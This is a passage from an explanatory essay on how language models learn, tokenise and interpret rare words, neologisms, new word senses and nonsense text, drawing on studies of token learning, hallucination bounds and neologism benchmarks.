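If rare words carry so little weight, models should learn them later. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured when a model learns individual tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and recorded its loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of test documents at many points during training. They treated each occurrence of a token separately, because "shot" may be easy to predict in one sentence and hard in another.

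The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a single token typically stayed level, dropped within a fairly short period and then levelled off again. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss at training step t:

loss(t) ≈ b + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

In the fitted curve, b is the final loss, Δ is the size of the drop, and λ sets how sudden the drop is. The *learning time* τ is the step at the centre of the drop. If the loss on a token falls from 8 to 2, τ is the step where the curve passes 5.

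Wang and colleagues found that the model learned the most frequent tokens earliest on average, and that the average learning time rose as tokens became rarer, with only small fluctuations. They give no formula for how much later the model learns a token that is half as common. The model had still not learned some tokens by the end of training.

The trend alone doesn't prove that rarity causes the delay. The model also learned tokens later when predicting them required long context, and it learned code later than general prose. An experiment on artificial arithmetic problems gives better evidence of cause. At three points in training, the researchers made selected problems more common in the training data. The model then learned more problems earlier and reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. But the extra examples helped only if the model was already close to learning that kind of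 problem, and more examples of much harder problems made little difference.

A rare word such as "doomscrolling" may be split into tokens that are each common elsewhere, so a model can learn every token early in training and still have seen the whole word only a few times. Particular combinations of tokens are rarer than the tokens themselves. Kunstner and Bach estimate that in a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the rarest one follows itself at most about once in a billion tokens. A model that can predict a word may also still be unable to define it.

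### What happens with rare facts

Counting how often a corpus conveys a word's meaning is hard, since a page can use a word without explaining it, but facts are easier to count. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

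Kandpal and colleagues then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for some of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that those documents caused the earlier success. Questions with few relevant documents were apparently not harder in themselves, because people given the background text did best on them. The researchers estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

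Models have improved a lot since then, but the gap persists. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of rarity, because the second topic has far fewer correct references to choose from.

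Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, explains why better training methods may not help much with obscure facts. A model can't work out the year a particular institution opened, so its weights have to store it, and picking one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits. Among 100 open-weight models, Li found that newer ones knew no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, even though models have become much better at reasoning for their size.

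A model can also store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and asked it to continue or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this test, but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

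This finding may apply to rare words too. Most of the reasoning models in KoAGE ran at their lowest setting, so some of the older words they could not define may have been in their weights. But the comparison is limited, because training collections probably contain many copies of Wikipedia, and even an obscure article there may be better represented than a slang word that appears on six web pages.

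### Estimating what a sample has missed

Some words are so rare that they do not appear in a given corpus at all. The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the items that a sample does not contain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, while working on German ciphers during the Second World War, found a simple way to estimate it from the items seen exactly once.

Suppose that item i has probability p(i), and draw N items independently. The chance that item i never appears is (1 − p(i))^N, so the expected missing mass is

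E[M(N)] = Σ p(i) · (1 − p(i))^N

For item i to appear exactly once, one of the N draws must produce it and the other N − 1 must not. The probability of that is N · p(i) · (1 − p(i))^(N−1). Write n₁ for the number of items seen once. Adding up over all items and dividing by N gives

E[n₁]/N = Σ p(i) · (1 − p(i))^(N−1) = E[M(N − 1)]

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass of a sample with one fewer item. In a large sample, one item makes little difference, so the *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass is n₁/N. Intuitively, the last word of the sample is new to the rest exactly when it occurs once in the whole sample.

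For example, a sample of 20 words from a group chat might contain one word six times, one four times, one three times, one twice and five words once each. The five words that occur once give an estimate of 5/20, or about a 25% chance that the next word is not in the sample. Using the observed frequencies would put that chance at zero.

A page about an unusual subject tends to repeat the subject's name, so the words in real text are not independent draws. As a result, fewer words occur exactly once, and the estimate can come out too low.

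The derivation has a more serious limit for new words because it assumes that the next item comes from the same source as the sample, with the same probabilities. A word coined after sampling ended had a probability of zero in that source, so it adds nothing to n₁ or to the missing mass. Suppose a corpus has an estimated missing mass of 0.1%, and a year later 0.5% of the words in an online forum are coinages from that year. Even if the forum otherwise matches the corpus, the chance of meeting an unseen word there is about 0.6%. Collecting more of the old text could reduce the 0.1% but not the 0.5%.

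### Why facts seen once imply errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate to derive a lower limit on a model's error rate. It extends a result that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

Their setting consists of questions about arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays. Every question has one correct answer, which chance determines independently of all the others, so no pattern helps with a fact that is missing from the data. The training data contain N examples of questions with either the correct answer or "I don't know". The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on these data satisfies

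error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays E is 364, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. If N is a billion, the third is also about 0.5 points. A singleton rate of 20% then implies an error rate of at least 19%, less δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone would be about 90 points, and the formula would guarantee nothing.

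These errors come from questions about facts that are missing from the training data, not from models forgetting facts they have seen only once. By the Good–Turing argument, the singleton rate estimates how often these questions will come up. A model that answers such a question with a date has to guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* describes an algorithm that memorises every training fact and still makes errors at about the singleton rate.

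The model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then δ would be large. δ is the difference between two totals for the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E: their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that if the two totals differ, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce its loss. The first stage of training should therefore make δ small, so that the model gives answers about as readily as its training text does.

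Post-training can change that, so the theorem doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants keep guessing because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. That could help explain why GPT-4 usually gave a wrong definition when it failed to define a neologism in NEO-BENCH.

### Is a word's meaning an arbitrary fact?

Kalai and colleagues do not apply their theorem to word meanings, and its assumptions fit some words much better than others. "Angel shot" is very close to the birthday case, because nothing in the phrase indicates a request for help. If it could plausibly mean any of 1,000 things, identifying the right one takes about ten bits of information, and a model that has not seen the phrase in training can't get them from the phrase alone.

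"Doomscrolling" is different because its parts rule out most meanings. If they leave only four candidates, two more bits are enough to identify the right one, and a guess has a fair chance of being correct. This fits the Korean results, where models defined far more of the transparent new words than of the opaque ones.

A text usually reveals a birthday only by stating it, whereas every sentence that uses a word, even an opaque one, gives some evidence of what the word means. A model might learn the meaning from one informative sentence but not from ten uninformative ones. A definition can also be partly right, which the theorem doesn't allow for. So we can't use the number of words that occur once in a corpus to predict what share of definitions a model will get wrong.

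The theorem also fails for coinages that appear after the training cutoff, because it assumes that the questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate source of error. The underlying argument still holds when a user presents a coinage without context and neither the training text nor the word's form determines its meaning. The model can then only guess or answer "I don't know."

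### How an average hides the problem

A model can be very bad at rare words and still have an excellent average score. Suppose that 1% of the words in a test are new expressions, and that a model interprets 95% of the other words correctly but only 15% of the new ones. Its overall score is

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 15% = 94.2%

With no deficit at all on new expressions, it would have scored 95%. A gap of 80 points has cost it 0.8 points.

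The overall loss that developers monitor in training can also improve while a model gets worse at predicting rare words. Kim trained small models that differed only in the size of their vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens. Increasing it from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens reduced the overall loss from 3.179 to 3.136, but the average loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.183 to 13.399. The probability of the typical rare word fell from about 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 660,000. A developer who looked only at the overall loss would choose the larger vocabulary without noticing this decline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar finding about weight decay, a routine procedure that shrinks a model's weights during training. It affects rare tokens most, and the effect isn't visible in the average loss.

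The average also understates how often users run into the problem. If 1% of words are new and they are scattered at random, about 18% of 20-word sentences contain at least one. Misinterpreting that one word can make the model misinterpret the whole sentence.

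## What does a model do with a form or sense it has not met?

A model has to process an unfamiliar expression even if its weights hold nothing about it. The tokenizer splits a new form into familiar fragments, while an old word used in a new sense keeps the same tokens as before.

### How a tokeniser splits a word

Most language models split text by *byte-pair encoding*, a method from data compression that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted for translation. It is still the de facto standard, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026). Before a model's training starts, a program builds the list of tokens from a sample of text:

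1. Split every word into single characters and mark where the word ends.
2. Count every pair of neighbouring units.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever it occurs, and record the merge.
4. Go back to step 2 until the list is as long as the developer wants.

Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny sample in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters "e" and "s" stand next to each other nine times, six times in "newest" and three times in "widest". Two other pairs also occur nine times, and the program takes the first one it counted. With an underscore for the end of a word, the first eight merges are:

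| Merge | Pair | Count | New unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + _ | 9 | est_ |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est_ | 6 | newest_ |

The tokeniser splits a new word into characters, then applies the recorded merges in the order they were recorded. It splits "lowest", which isn't in the sample, into "low" and "est_", the parts an English speaker would choose.

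Suppose a film critic coins "newestern" for a western set in the present day. Merges 1 and 2 produce "est", merges 6 and 7 produce "new", and no other merges apply. The result is "new", "est", "e", "r", "n" and the end marker. No fragment contains "west", because the two source words share a "w" and the tokeniser has assigned it to "new". The first two fragments together spell "newest".

Real tokenisers make many thousands of merges, but they also choose them by frequency alone. *SampoNLP* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the resulting fragments often don't match morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Unigram tokenisation matches morphemes better, but developers seldom use it because it is harder to implement and takes more resources.

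### When the fragments help

Splitting a new word into fragments helps most when the word keeps its parts intact. Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare words from German text and found 56 compounds, 21 names, 6 loanwords and 5 words with a transparent ending, such as *süßlich* ("sweetish"). A translator could work out most of these from smaller units. In English-to-German translation, a system that split words scored 41.8 on rare words, compared with 36.8 for a system that kept words whole and looked up rare ones in a dictionary. But on words absent from the training data, the system that split words scored 33.6, and the dictionary system scored 36.8.

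Fragments help less with abbreviations and blends such as the Korean *gapbunssa*, which keep little of their source words, so a model has to get more of the meaning from context. In the KoAGE study by Kim and colleagues, adding one usage sentence raised definition scores by 13 points for institutional terms, two-thirds of which are noun sequences with visible parts. The gain was 20–21 points for the other two groups, which include colloquial words.

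Sound play can be misleading. Chinese internet users write 雨女无瓜 (*yu nü wu gua*) for a similar-sounding phrase that means "none of your business". The characters they use mean "rain", "woman", "no" and "melon".

### Joining the fragments again

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. The early layers combine the tokens that make up a word. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan, Oren and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 real words of two to four tokens and nonwords made by shuffling the tokens. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with 89% accuracy from the numbers at the last token.

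In another test, Kaplan and colleagues inserted those numbers into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. The model reproduced 77% of the multi-token words using the numbers from at least one layer. They argue that the model retrieves a stored version of the whole word from its weights. A newly coined word presumably has no stored version, so the model has to work from the fragments and the context.

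Models can fail to join the pieces of even ordinary words. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, artificially split words that have their own token. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted sensible next words, such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". Yet the second split follows the word's structure, so a tokeniser that split words at morpheme boundaries would not prevent every such failure.

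Busigin and Pinter measured success by comparing the model's internal state for the split word with its state for the whole word. This method works only for words that have their own token, so it can't show how often models fail to join the pieces of a coinage.

### Chinese neologisms sorted by formation

In *CNEO-BENCH*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a new word's difficulty depends on the way it is formed. They collected 4,759 Chinese neologisms from slang wikis, dictionaries and other websites and sorted them into nine types. They asked 18 models to define each expression without context or extended reasoning. Another model marked the definitions right or wrong, and agreed with human markers on 95% of a sample of 1,000.

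Kimi-K2.5, a large Chinese model, scored highest at 67.7%, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.9%. Twelve of the 18 models scored below 40%, and all twelve had 32 billion parameters or fewer. Three native speakers who knew Chinese internet slang averaged 85.6% on a sample. The table gives the percentage of correct definitions for each type.

| How people formed the expression | Example | Items | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.1 | People |
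|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initials of a Chinese phrase in Latin letters | *yyds*, "forever legendary" | 192 | 76.6 | 47.4 | 91.0 |
| Initials of an English phrase | *ACG*, "anime, comics, games" | 58 | 79.3 | 74.1 | 84.5 |
| Characters that sound like the original | "rain woman no melon" | 377 | 70.8 | 48.8 | 94.0 |
| Numbers that sound like the original | *886*, "bye-bye" | 29 | 72.4 | 44.8 | 82.8 |
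| New word | "keyboard warrior" | 1,161 | 66.1 | 49.1 | 87.0 |
| New sense of an old word | "fish farming", for keeping several romantic prospects | 850 | 67.1 | 54.9 | 83.0 |
| Character split into its components | 彳亍 for 行, "okay" | 23 | 82.6 | 21.7 | 95.7 |
| Set phrase, often from a viral video | "out of tricks, can bite a lighter" | 1,667 | 67.6 | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| Foreign borrowing | "culture festival", from Japanese | 402 | 61.7 | 42.5 | 80.0 |

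GPT-5.1 fell furthest behind Kimi-K2.5 on split characters and on the initials of Chinese phrases, both of which depend on conventions of written Chinese. There were only 23 split characters, however. GPT-5.1 did almost as well as Kimi-K2.5 on the initials of English phrases.

The human advantage is slightly smaller than the averages suggest, because the human sample contained relatively few set phrases, which people found hardest. With the nine types weighted as they were in the models' scores, people would have averaged about 83%. The participants also used Chinese social media, and someone who doesn't might have done worse than Kimi-K2.5.

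The benchmark also doesn't separate expressions that appeared before each model's cutoff from those that appeared after it, so a wrong definition can mean that the model had never met the expression or had met it too seldom. Zhao and colleagues provided usage sentences for 1,058 expressions that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define. The three models could define 37–50% of these expressions when given one sentence and 53–67% when given three. Another model had written the sentences from the reference definitions, so they may have been more informative than ordinary posts.

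### Knowing the meaning but missing the original

Zhao and colleagues also asked the models for the original form behind each homophone, number expression and split character. Models often failed to give it even when they had defined the expression correctly. Kimi-K2.5 missed the original form for 28% of the homophones it had defined correctly, DeepSeek-V3.2 for 24% and Gemma 3 27B for 54%. For split characters, Kimi-K2.5 missed 39% and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 57%.

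In many of these failures, the model gave a paraphrase. Kimi-K2.5 correctly defined 石乐志 (*shi le zhi*) as a pun on a similar-sounding phrase for "lost one's wits", but when asked for the original phrase, it answered with a word for dementia. The expression "666" praises someone's skill because the Chinese for "six" sounds like a word for "slick". When asked about it, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a different slang word of praise.

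Zhao and colleagues suggest that training text mostly uses such expressions without explaining where they come from, so a model learns the meaning but no reliable way to recover the original. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the "lost one's wits" case the definition had already named the original phrase. They also suggest that models have far more practice at giving meanings than at restoring forms, and tend to give the meaning even when a user asks for the original form. This fits the "lost one's wits" case better.

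The instructions may have made this worse. For homophones and numbers, the answer was supposed to be close in sound and length, but also "the most common and natural expression", which could favour an everyday synonym. Only an exact match counted as correct, so some answers failed because of one extra character. Among the homophones that Kimi-K2.5 defined but failed to restore, only 38% of the answers were paraphrases, while 33% were unrelated expressions and 27% repeated the homophone.

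As in KoAGE, a correct definition is poor evidence that a model has analysed the form.

### What people hear in an invented word

A pseudoword, unlike an abbreviation or a pun, has no original expression to recover, but people still form impressions of what it might mean. English speakers may associate "gl-" with light because of "glitter" and "glow", and Italian speakers may think an invented word ending in *-etta* means something small.

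*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used two earlier Italian experiments to test whether language models form impressions of pseudowords similar to people's. In the first, 60 people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* ("alcoholism"), and chose which of two pseudowords, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. In the second, another 60 people saw a pseudoword, such as *troganerio*, and chose between two real words, such as *plotone* ("platoon") and *assessore* ("councillor"). Each experiment had 50 items.

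The task has no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often a model's choice matched each person's. They compared five language models with fastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by all its overlapping letter sequences. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

| | Two pseudowords to choose from | Two real words to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 66.3 | 58.1 |
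| GPT-4o | 50.2–53.8 | 56.4–59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2–54.3 | 55.5–58.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5–52.8 | 55.5–58.3 |
| o4-mini | 54.2–56.1 | 57.8–58.5 |
| Minerva-7B | 54.8–58.8 | 44.3–50.7 |

The ranges cover two prompts, one of which told the model to answer as a young native speaker of Italian, but that instruction made no consistent difference. With pseudowords as options, only Minerva-7B was significantly above chance, and only with the plain prompt. One such result among ten tests could easily be luck. With real words as options, the other four models were above chance with at least one prompt and did about as well as fastText.

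People also disagreed a great deal. Given the variation that Chen and colleagues report, no fixed set of answers could have matched more than about 71% of the individual choices. A score of 66% is therefore close to the maximum, and 58% is better than it would be if 100% were possible. fastText also had an advantage, because the designers of the experiments had used it to select the items. But a program can match people's choices only if it responds to cues similar to those people use, and most of the language models apparently did not in the first experiment.

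Chen and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative. The first is tokenisation. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits *mesetta* into "mes" and "etta", which preserves the ending, but it splits *silargloipe* into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which gives an Italian reader a clue. fastText uses every overlapping sequence of letters, so it can't lose a cue this way. The second explanation is that most of the models learned from far more English than Italian. Minerva-7B, which learned mainly from Italian and English, is a weak test of this because it is much smaller than the others. All five models are from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better.

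### When the familiar sense wins

A familiar word in a new sense brings its old meaning with it. A short calculation shows how the old meaning can win even when the context favours the new one. *This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measured mechanism inside language models.*

Take "ice" as drivers of electric cars use it, for a petrol or diesel car in a charging space. Suppose that, before any context, frozen water has a probability of 99% and the car has 1%. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

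odds after the context = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the context if "ice" means the car, divided by its probability if "ice" means frozen water. If the words "in the last bay again" are ten times as likely when "ice" means the car, the odds of that sense rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. The context clearly favours the new sense, but frozen water is still about ten times as probable.

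The choice reverses only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 99. A second, independent clue with a ratio of ten, such as a complaint about a flat battery, raises the odds to 100:99 and the probability to just over 50%. A third such clue raises it to 91%. A single strong clue can also be enough, as in "the ice drove off at noon". But if the new sense had started with a probability of one in 10,000, the ratio would have to exceed 9,999.

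The calculation works only if the new sense is already among the candidates. A model that has never met that sense must also work out what it could be, which it cannot do by weighing known senses against each other.

*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) examined "may" and "must", which can express permission and obligation respectively, or how likely something is. Larger models favoured the more common sense when the context left the meaning unclear, but could choose the less common one when the context supported it.

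An explicit definition usually influences a model much more than a contextual clue does. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, told nine models that familiar Mandarin nouns had new meanings, for example that the word for "programmer" now meant "apple", and asked them to translate sentences into English. The models used the new meaning 75% of the time overall, with 86% in sentences that suited the new meaning and 64% in those that suited the old one. After allowing for differences between words and models, the odds of using the new meaning were about eight times as high in sentences that suited it. The models used the new meaning less often for frequent words (71%) than for rare ones (79%), as one would expect if they have stronger priors for frequent words.

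Models can also follow a definition too readily. When Wu and colleagues told models to ignore the new meaning, the models still used it 60% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so in 29% of these cases without extended reasoning and in none with it.

A word's old meaning can still affect a model's output even when the model favors the new one. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models a glossary that defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". One small Gemma model gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". When the glossary defined "class" as "forest" instead, the ratio was about 19 million. All 11 models showed this kind of interference on average.

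Wang's results also show why the calculation about "ice" is only an illustration. If models multiplied prior odds by evidence, each extra unit of log prior odds for "hospital" would reduce the lead of "forest" by one unit. The measured reduction was about 0.11 units on average, and there was no clear effect when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one. In the other cases, a strong prior did make the new meaning harder to follow, but by much less than multiplication would predict.

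### How much does tokenisation explain?

The best evidence that tokenisation causes errors comes from changing only how the text is split into tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for words whose initials spell a given five-letter string. Its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.4% when every character in the prompt was a separate token. Abbreviations, altered spellings and pseudowords also require attention to individual letters or sounds, so tokenisation probably contributes to errors on them.

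But models still perform well when familiar text is split in unusual ways. In the same study, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93% of its performance on 20 English benchmarks when the researchers split the text at random, and 91% when they split it into single characters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% and 79%. Results are worse in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports average losses of 10–24% across 27 languages with random splits, depending on the model. The losses were larger in languages whose text tokenisers already break into many pieces.

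These benchmarks show that a model can often recover a known word from strange fragments. When a model fails on a coinage, the lack of a stored meaning may therefore matter more than the split. But the benchmarks consist mostly of words that the models already know, so they don't show that splitting a coinage is harmless.

The Chinese abbreviations "ACG", from an English phrase, and "yyds", from a Chinese one, are both short strings of Latin letters, so they pose much the same problem for a tokeniser. Yet GPT-5.1 defined 74% of the abbreviations from English phrases and only 47% of those from Chinese phrases, and the small Qwen3-4B defined 41% and 9%. Here too, the gap seems better explained by how often the models had seen the expressions, or by how hard it is to get from the letters to the phrase, than by how the tokeniser splits them.

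Tokenisation explains least about how models handle new senses, because even a tokeniser that split every word perfectly would give "ice" the same tokens in its old and new senses. Yet Kimi-K2.5 defined new senses about as often as new words (67% against 66%), and GPT-5.1 defined new senses only slightly more often (55% against 49%). In NEO-BENCH, models did worse on new senses than on new forms.

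Models do much better when they can compare uses. Zhao and colleagues showed them four sentences containing the same word, three using its ordinary sense and one using the new sense. Kimi-K2.5 picked the new use 98% of the time. A model could do this by finding the use that differed from the other three, without knowing what the new sense was.

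## Can a model work out a new expression from context?

Spotting an unusual use of a word is easier than working out what the word means there. The KoAGE results showed that a usage sentence helps with the meaning. Researchers have also tested how much models can understand from context alone, using passages in which almost every meaningful word is replaced with gibberish. The results on these passages are the strongest evidence against the claim that models handle new expressions poorly.

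### Translating nonsense

Readers can follow some of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" because it keeps many ordinary words and because invented ones such as "slithy" resemble real words. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) removed most of that help by replacing the content words of English passages, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, with random pronounceable strings chosen not to resemble real words. They kept the word order, function words such as "the" and "in", and endings such as "-ed" and "-ing". For example, "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk".

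By itself, that sentence could describe a man doing almost anything to an object. But when a model received the whole passage, also written in nonsense words, it translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair". One likely clue is that a woman earlier in the passage "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down". People often pull up a chair and sit down, and few other objects fit that pattern.

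Gemini 2.5 Pro did similarly well on a passage about American law. It recovered the point that a state law is invalid if it conflicts with federal law, but changed an example about hearing aid labels to one about cigarette labels. The passage came from a published paper, so it may have been in the training data. The researchers therefore also used an ESPN article on the day it appeared and a Reddit post a few days old.

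The ESPN article was about American football. Gemini correctly produced the phrase "88 receptions for 884 yards", helped by the numbers, which the researchers had left in place. It also recovered a one-year deal for $12 million, but it named the wrong teams and described a player's seven mediocre years as seasons of "steady growth".

The Reddit user had asked whether *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch breakfast bacon, is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 produced a question about whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers restored just the word "Netherlands" to the nonsense text, o3 produced a question about *rookvlees*, a Dutch smoked beef, and got nearly everything else right.

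Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also had a model play *The Gostak*, a text adventure game in an invented vocabulary. Without web access, models could not define the game's words. After ten minutes of play, the model correctly defined "dape" as a valid command, presumably because the game answers bad input with "That's not a dape I recognise". Many of its other definitions were vague. For example, it defined one word as an action that has something to do with "gitches".

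### How accurate are the translations?

Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, measured this ability on 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, averaging 557 tokens. Their main results are for GPT-5.1 with a medium amount of reasoning. A separate program converted each original and its translation into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then computed their similarity, where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between each translation and a random passage from the same genre, so the translations captured something specific to their originals.

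A translation can score about 0.6 and still contain serious errors. In one original sentence, an old mare grazes in a sunny hillside pasture, but in a translation that scored 0.64, a young person plays by a path. The translation keeps the idea of someone moving about restlessly in case the next spot is better, but gets most of the details wrong. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that a middling score can mean either the right gist with wrong details or the wrong gist with some correct details.

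They call the models' performance "clearly superhuman", which is probably right, but they have not yet measured how well people do on the same passages. People can also work out some meaning from nonsense. In an earlier experiment, adults read a children's story in which "stronk" replaced "cricket". Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as its meaning, while nobody did so without reading the story.

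### How grammar narrows the meaning

The grammar around a word limits what kind of thing it can mean. Lupyan and Yang cite an experiment from 1957 in which young children took "sibbing" to be an action, "a sib" an object and "any sib" a substance. Sentence patterns also have meanings. People don't normally sneeze objects, but "He sneezed the napkin off the table" makes sense because sentences of this form describe someone making a thing move.

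A sentence's grammar alone leaves many possible meanings for an unknown word. In "he lorped it on the molp", the verb could mean "put", "laid" or "hung". If the sentence begins "There was nowhere else to leave the car", the verb almost certainly means "parked". A neighbouring sentence can help even if it is also nonsense, because its grammar rules out some meanings too. No single sentence determines the meanings, but few sets of meanings fit all the sentences at once, and general knowledge makes some of those sets much more likely than others. For example, models translated the blank in "my BLANK and I" as "partner" or "spouse" in one passage and as "dog" in a passage about training a dog.

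Lupyan and Yang removed some cues to see which ones matter. Translations got worse when the researchers also turned auxiliary verbs such as "can" into nonsense, and when they removed most punctuation, or capital letters and numerals. Passages with a higher share of function words tended to produce better translations. Replacing every nonsense word with "BLANK" did not lower the average score, even though this hid where the same word recurred. When models received passages one sentence at a time, their translations improved as the text accumulated.

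Models were best at recovering common words such as "think" and "want", and how common the original word was predicted success better than how often it occurred in the passage. New expressions often name something unusual, so models may find them harder to work out. But an unfamiliar expression in a user's message normally has familiar words around it, which makes it much easier to interpret than a page of gibberish.

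### Had the models seen the passages before?

A model might simply recognise a disguised text from its training data. Models can identify "Jabberwocky" itself even when "BLANK" replaces nearly all of its content words. Of the 150 passages, an excerpt from *Great Expectations* scored highest, at 0.99.

Lupyan and Yang checked this with nine pairs of passages of similar length, vocabulary and content. One passage in each pair came from a source known to be in OpenAI's training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The average score was 0.69 for the known sources and 0.61 for the essays. This difference was not statistically significant, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for familiar texts. Models can evidently translate passages that were not in their training data, though the only perfect translations were of texts that were.

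The essays may also be less unfamiliar than they seem. In one essay about a film, the name of the character Chow Mo-wan became "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", and the model translated it as "Chow". A random string can't reveal a surname, so although the model had not read the essay, it had almost certainly read about the film and recognised it from the outline of its plot. The ESPN article and the Reddit post are better tests in this respect, because their events were new as well as their wording. On those, the models got the general situation right but many of the details wrong.

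### When the prompt defines the word

Users can also tell a model what a word means. Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2023) tested this in *WINODICT*, on models that are now very old. They started from pairs of sentences in which one word determines what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. The researchers replaced "feared" with the invented word "plested" and "advocated" with "sparned", and added a dictionary definition of each. A model can then identify the right people only if it uses the definition.

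The benchmark has 496 such sentences from two older collections, Winograd and WinoGrande. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, and random guessing would score 50%. The models saw five worked examples first, and the people saw none.

| | Winograd, invented word | Winograd, original | WinoGrande, invented word | WinoGrande, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 78.6 | 95.6 | 68.5 | 85.8 |
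| GPT-3 Davinci | 72.9 | 91.1 | 61.3 | 72.5 |
| People | 91.7 | 96.5 | 83.3 | 94.0 |

PaLM, a Google model from 2022, lost about 17 points on both collections, while people lost 5 and 11. Without a definition, its score fell to about 52%, so it was using the definition. On the Winograd sentences, it did much better with a synonym (88.4%) than with a definition (78.6%), perhaps because it could substitute one word for the other, but real neologisms rarely have exact synonyms.

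PaLM did worse on familiar words with new definitions than on invented words, which fits the finding that an old sense can interfere with a new one. Putting a definition before the sentence may also have lowered its scores. On the original Winograd sentences, its score fell from 95.6% to 85.5% when the researchers added a definition of the ordinary word, even though it didn't need one.

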